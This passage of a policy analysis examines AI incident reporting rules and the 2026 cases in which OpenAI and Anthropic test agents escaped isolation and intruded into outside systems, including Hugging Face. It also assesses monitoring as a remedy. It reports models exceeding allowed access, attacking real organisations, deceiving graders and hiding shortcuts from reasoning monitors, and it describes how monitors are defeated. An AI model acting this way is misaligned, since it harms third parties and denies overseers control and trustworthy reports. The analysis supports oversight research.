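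Ezell and colleagues have proposed a way to find the causes when an agent is involved. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an individual's mistake back to the organisation's practices, and divide the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, the tools and the information available.
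- **Cognitive errors** are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

Replit's deletion probably involved scaffolding that did not check commands against the freeze and access to a live database. The model may also have misread the empty query results. An investigator who looked only at that error might recommend a better model and overlook the need for a separate database.

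Investigators need the agent's activity logs, information about its tools, and either documentation of the system or direct access to it to test such explanations. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in its report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. This distinction is sensible because a full log may contain private messages and passwords that an agency does not need for every incident.

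Sidhu and colleagues add that companies should preserve organisational details, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to work. For Grok's unapproved prompt change in May 2025, a record of who edited the prompt and how that person avoided review would be at least as useful as Grok's replies. The log should also include changes to an agent's permissions, since these can make a previously harmless command destructive.

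A company has to start keeping these records before it knows anything is wrong. Article 73 also forbids a provider that is investigating an incident from changing the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Saving a copy of the faulty version before rolling it back would usually preserve the evidence without delaying the repair.

It is harder to decide how long companies should keep logs. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. If that minimum had applied to Raine's conversations, OpenAI could have deleted the flags from December 2024 by the end of June 2025, two months before the family sued. But keeping everyone's conversations for years would be a serious intrusion, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that privacy concerns remain even when companies replace users' names. A reasonable compromise might be to delete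 ordinary logs fairly soon but keep those connected with serious flags for longer, with access tightly restricted.

### Reports and enforcement so far

The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. The summary will contain only combined, anonymous information, so it may not show what happened in any one incident. New York's first summary is due in 2028, according to IRMI.

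The EU's AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final version had still not appeared by July 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had a reporting template since 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

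The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its first targets may be OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments in 2026 and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Neither report establishes that the companies broke the law.

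Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events. Some argue that its research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers work on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could say they were running laboratory tests that went wrong, while the Commission could answer that the tests were no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents entered other people's computers.

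## The argument for closer monitoring of autonomous models, and the objections

The test incidents that may lead to the European Commission's first investigations have also become the main evidence for a broader argument about autonomous AI. It has four steps:

1. Harm grew because nobody saw what an AI system was doing, or because nobody who saw it acted in time.
2. Closer monitoring would have changed that.
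3. Autonomous systems act faster than chatbots and have wider access, so they can do more damage before anyone responds.
4. Monitoring must therefore grow with autonomy.

Many people who call for closer monitoring of autonomous models also want somebody to act on the alerts. These are separate demands, because a model can be monitored even if nobody reads the alerts, and the difference matters a great deal in the cases of 2025.

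### Who makes the argument

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, makes one of the fullest arguments for closer monitoring. It wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October 2026 METR added that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because agents are starting to cover up evidence of their actions.

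Developers accept much of this. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that watching its test logs in real time "would have helped to surface the problem sooner". OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model bypasses security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

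Legislators from both main US parties have criticised OpenAI's monitoring. In a letter on the website of House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez wrote that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight" in a letter. Three state legislators called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and asked companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and that 42 attorneys general opened a wider inquiry.

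### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. Some of the models reached systems outside the test, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
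|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment | Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led OpenAI's staff to a compromised internal service | They took the service offline; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI did not notice that its models were inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
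| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know whose agents were responsible | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own models | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI received a relevant alert two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams had already seen an agent gain forbidden internet access. The company concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" not to have taken stronger action once researchers knew. The episode is therefore a better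 argument for stronger escalation than for more alerts.

These were tests, not deployed products, and OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It later found that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour. Its software for blocking dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' output, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. Giving the models the instructions and software that customers' coding agents receive could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

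Those results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour without payment. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes.

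OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Staff began on 23 July and eventually checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July they had found three incidents, spread across six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest was from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the access.

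The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. The record had existed for about seven months before anyone at the company recognised what it contained. The discovery brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

These events count as incidents under the OECD's definitions because the development of AI systems caused actual harm. In one, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. But the usual safeguards were off, so these events are weak evidence about products in ordinary use. The 2025 cases are a fairer test of the argument for closer monitoring.

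### Whether closer monitoring would have helped in 2025

The table sorts the eleven episodes by how monitoring performed. The last column is a judgement about what would have reduced the harm most.

| Monitoring in 2025 | Episodes | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, or blind to the fault for too long | GPT-4o update; Grok's posts in May and July | Better tests and gradual release, with monitoring as a second defence |
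| Effective but late | Both Claude Code campaigns | Faster detection |
| Gave a warning that did not lead to adequate action | Adam Raine (allegedly); Tumbler Ridge; Waymo | Rules on who must act and how soon |
| Had little to add | Grok's image edits; Replit; Kenwood High School | Limits on the feature or agent; a way to withdraw an alert |

The case for closer monitoring is strongest for the Claude Code campaigns. The attackers were customers using ordinary functions of the product, so Anthropic could hardly have stopped them by limiting what the tool could do. It had to identify them from their behaviour, and doing so sooner would have given them less time inside other people's networks.

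Monitoring would also have shortened Grok's July episode, in which an update that led to hateful replies stayed live for 16 hours. It might have exposed the milder flattery that remained after OpenAI's April rollback.

The argument is much weaker for cases in which a warning already existed. OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages, and another flag would have changed nothing. OpenAI's staff had read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations, and Waymo's engineers knew in October why their cars were passing school buses. Nobody acted in time, but that doesn't show that closer monitoring was needed.

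Monitoring was largely irrelevant in the remaining cases. Replit's agent deleted the database with a single command, so an alert would have arrived after the damage. Grok posted its altered pictures in public, where xAI could already see them. At Kenwood High School, the monitoring system itself produced the false alarm that led police to handcuff a student.

By this rough count, closer monitoring would have been the best remedy in two of the eleven episodes and would have helped in three more.

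### Speed, access and autonomy

One argument for more monitoring of autonomous systems is that they act quickly. The Decoder reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. At ten seconds per action, a person would have needed about 49 hours to read them all.

Agents' access is another reason to monitor them closely. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of an earlier METR report, notes that agents inside AI companies work with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next models. Companies also can't count on agents to report each other. According to Platformer, the investigators at OpenAI found only three to six examples of agents that even briefly considered alerting a person to the hacking.

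Some supporters of closer monitoring cite the Claude Code espionage campaign. SANS, a security training organisation, described it as part of a shift "from assistance to agency" in how attackers use AI. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had simulated a loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Such an exercise partly reflects its designers' assumptions, although the delays at OpenAI a year later fit the result rather well.

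The 2025 cases only partly support a link between autonomy and harm. Replit's agent and Claude Code acted quickly and with wide access. But the deaths followed conversations with a chatbot that could not take actions for its users, and Waymo's self-driving cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In the Agent Incident Registry, harm appeared to rise with autonomy, but the pattern disappeared once Kumar and colleagues controlled for the source of the records.

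A company that decided how much to monitor each model by its autonomy alone would therefore monitor too little when a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers. The severity and reversibility of the possible harm seem to be at least as good a guide.

Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. An alert that reaches someone in half an hour can interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but not a deletion that takes a second. To stop the deletion, software has to check the command before it runs, which is closer to a permission check than to monitoring.

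### Permissions, slower release and liability

Other remedies compete with monitoring for money and attention. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, thinks safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and "which actions require approval" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Replit's separate databases are a good example of such limits. Anthropic likewise believes none of its test incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

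Restricting a model's permissions helps only if the model can't get around the restrictions. OpenAI had controls meant to isolate its models, but the models got around them. Limits on access also do little about harm that a chatbot causes through conversation.

Slower release would have helped more than closer monitoring in several of the 2025 cases. Adam Raine's father told a Senate panel that OpenAI had put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). xAI could have held back Grok's image editor until it had blocked sexualised edits of real people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the industry meets its problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought" (Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*).

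Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to look for the right problem. OpenAI's release evaluations in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, so running them for another month would not have revealed it, though spending that month listening to the testers who had doubts might have.

Liability leaves the choice of remedy to the company, but if it has to pay for the harm its system does, it has a reason to find whichever control works best, whether that is monitoring, a permission or a delay. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, points out that if a person had done what OpenAI's models did, "it would be a felony".

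But courts are slow, and the Raine family's lawsuit remains undecided more than 15 months after they filed it. Liability can also discourage monitoring, since a company that reads more conversations learns more that a plaintiff can use against it. Legislators could reduce this problem by making companies liable for what reasonable monitoring would have found, not just for what they knew.

The kill switch in the title of Lieu's article would make it easier to intervene, and OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company, but someone must still be willing to use them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff considered whether to stop the test and advised that they did not have to.

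### A few vivid cases and an unknown rate

Dramatic failures attract attention out of proportion to how often they happen. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel urged people to "put things in perspective" (*Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, 2026).

Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to estimate a rate from individual cases. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The wider search included a very large number of runs in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the lower rate mostly reflects what Anthropic chose to search. Four of the seven runs also repeated the same exercise, so they are closer to one event than to four.

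A better measure would be how often a model attacks real systems when it has both the opportunity and a reason. Anthropic tried to estimate this by recreating parts of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so their rate may overstate how often they would harm real systems. Still, the overall rate may be low more because the dangerous conditions rarely arose than because the models behaved well in them.

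There is also evidence that the publicised cases were not isolated. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about agents they used internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". These are also counts, without a measure of how much work the agents did in total.

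A low rate of intrusions is not a good reason to stop monitoring, because companies run so many tests. At a rate of one in 23,500, a million comparable runs would produce about 43 intrusions. But without a better estimate of the rate and the likely damage, nobody can work out how much monitoring is worth its cost.

### Misconfiguration and misalignment

Another objection is that the summer's incidents resulted from ordinary security mistakes, such as misconfigured systems, rather than from misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Representative Casar's office blamed OpenAI's incidents on "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (sandboxing means isolating a program from everything around it). If that is the whole explanation, companies need better engineers more than they need to monitor their models' behaviour.

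Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

Anthropic later revised its explanation of the incidents. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having relied on what Claude "said it believed". When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

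The results of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are hard to explain by misconfiguration. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took two unsanctioned actions that the task did not require, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office.

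Both explanations can be true of the same event. Closing the connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but a reckless model remains a danger the next time somebody leaves a connection open. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

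Software that detects an attack on an outside system can be useful whatever caused the attack, so the cause matters less for monitoring than for other remedies. Knowing the cause is more important when deciding afterwards whether to repair the model or the system around it.

### Cost and false comfort

Companies can monitor on this scale only by using AI to do most of the reading. In Anthropic's wide search, simple software picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Claude reviewed them. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than 400 years to review them.

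Closer monitoring has drawbacks besides the computing it requires. OpenAI introduced its first new controls "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, in an effort that mostly predated the July disclosures. Monitoring customers also intrudes on their privacy and produces false positives, both of which made OpenAI cautious about calling the police.

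Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

False confidence in monitoring may be a more serious problem than its cost. Suppose a monitor stops 80 per cent of harmful actions, and the company trusts it enough to give AI agents six times as many risky tasks. The harm that gets through would be 20 per cent higher than with no monitor and the original number of tasks. A mediocre monitor can thus leave people worse off if managers relax other controls because they trust it.

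Anthropic's experience gives some reason for concern. The company uses automated monitors to find training exercises that reward cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer. A METR employee also spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in March 2026 METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

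These findings suggest that a company should regularly test its monitors with staged misbehaviour, and should not rely on a monitor to justify giving an agent more freedom until someone has tried to defeat that monitor. They don't show that monitoring is useless.

### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software can read it. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the software that graded them. The company calculates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

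Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If the scoring software penalises a model for writing that it is about to take a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the honest solution.

On 13 October 2026 Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

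Developers can train on a model's written reasoning even when they try not to. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused this in a fraction of its runs, and it has since added technical protections.

Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without this kind of training. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning-based monitors on the summer's incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic also supplies classifiers with Claude Fable 5 that screen the model's inputs and outputs for prohibited cyber activity. These would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth.

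Newer models may also be harder to monitor. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal also wrote that safety researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make investigations like the one in July harder.

If written reasoning becomes less reliable, the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend become more important. A log of commands would still show that an agent had deleted a database, even if the plan never appeared in its written reasoning.

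### What companies have changed since

OpenAI's most useful change is to how it handles alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity in its research, and the most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

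At the speed of the July attack, an hour's delay would allow nearly 300 actions, but that is under 2 per cent of the attack's total. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. These rules cover its own research but not users' conversations with ChatGPT, where the failures of 2025 occurred.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July and resumed them after adding new protections. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. A new classifier blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

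- They should verify that the test environment is isolated before every test.
- They should tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- They should check that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot solve a task often look for a way outside it.
- They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously.

Anthropic has also tightened its criteria for dismissing a warning about a training exercise. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

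Outside investigators have gained some access, but only on terms the companies accept. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their data came from a single week. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Fortune (2026) argued that a regulator should be able to compel companies to hand over evidence. It cited the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Common Dreams reports a similar proposal for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, the board now examining Waymo's school bus violations.

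Such access has already helped to check the new monitoring. On 22 October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found "a number of novel vulnerabilities".
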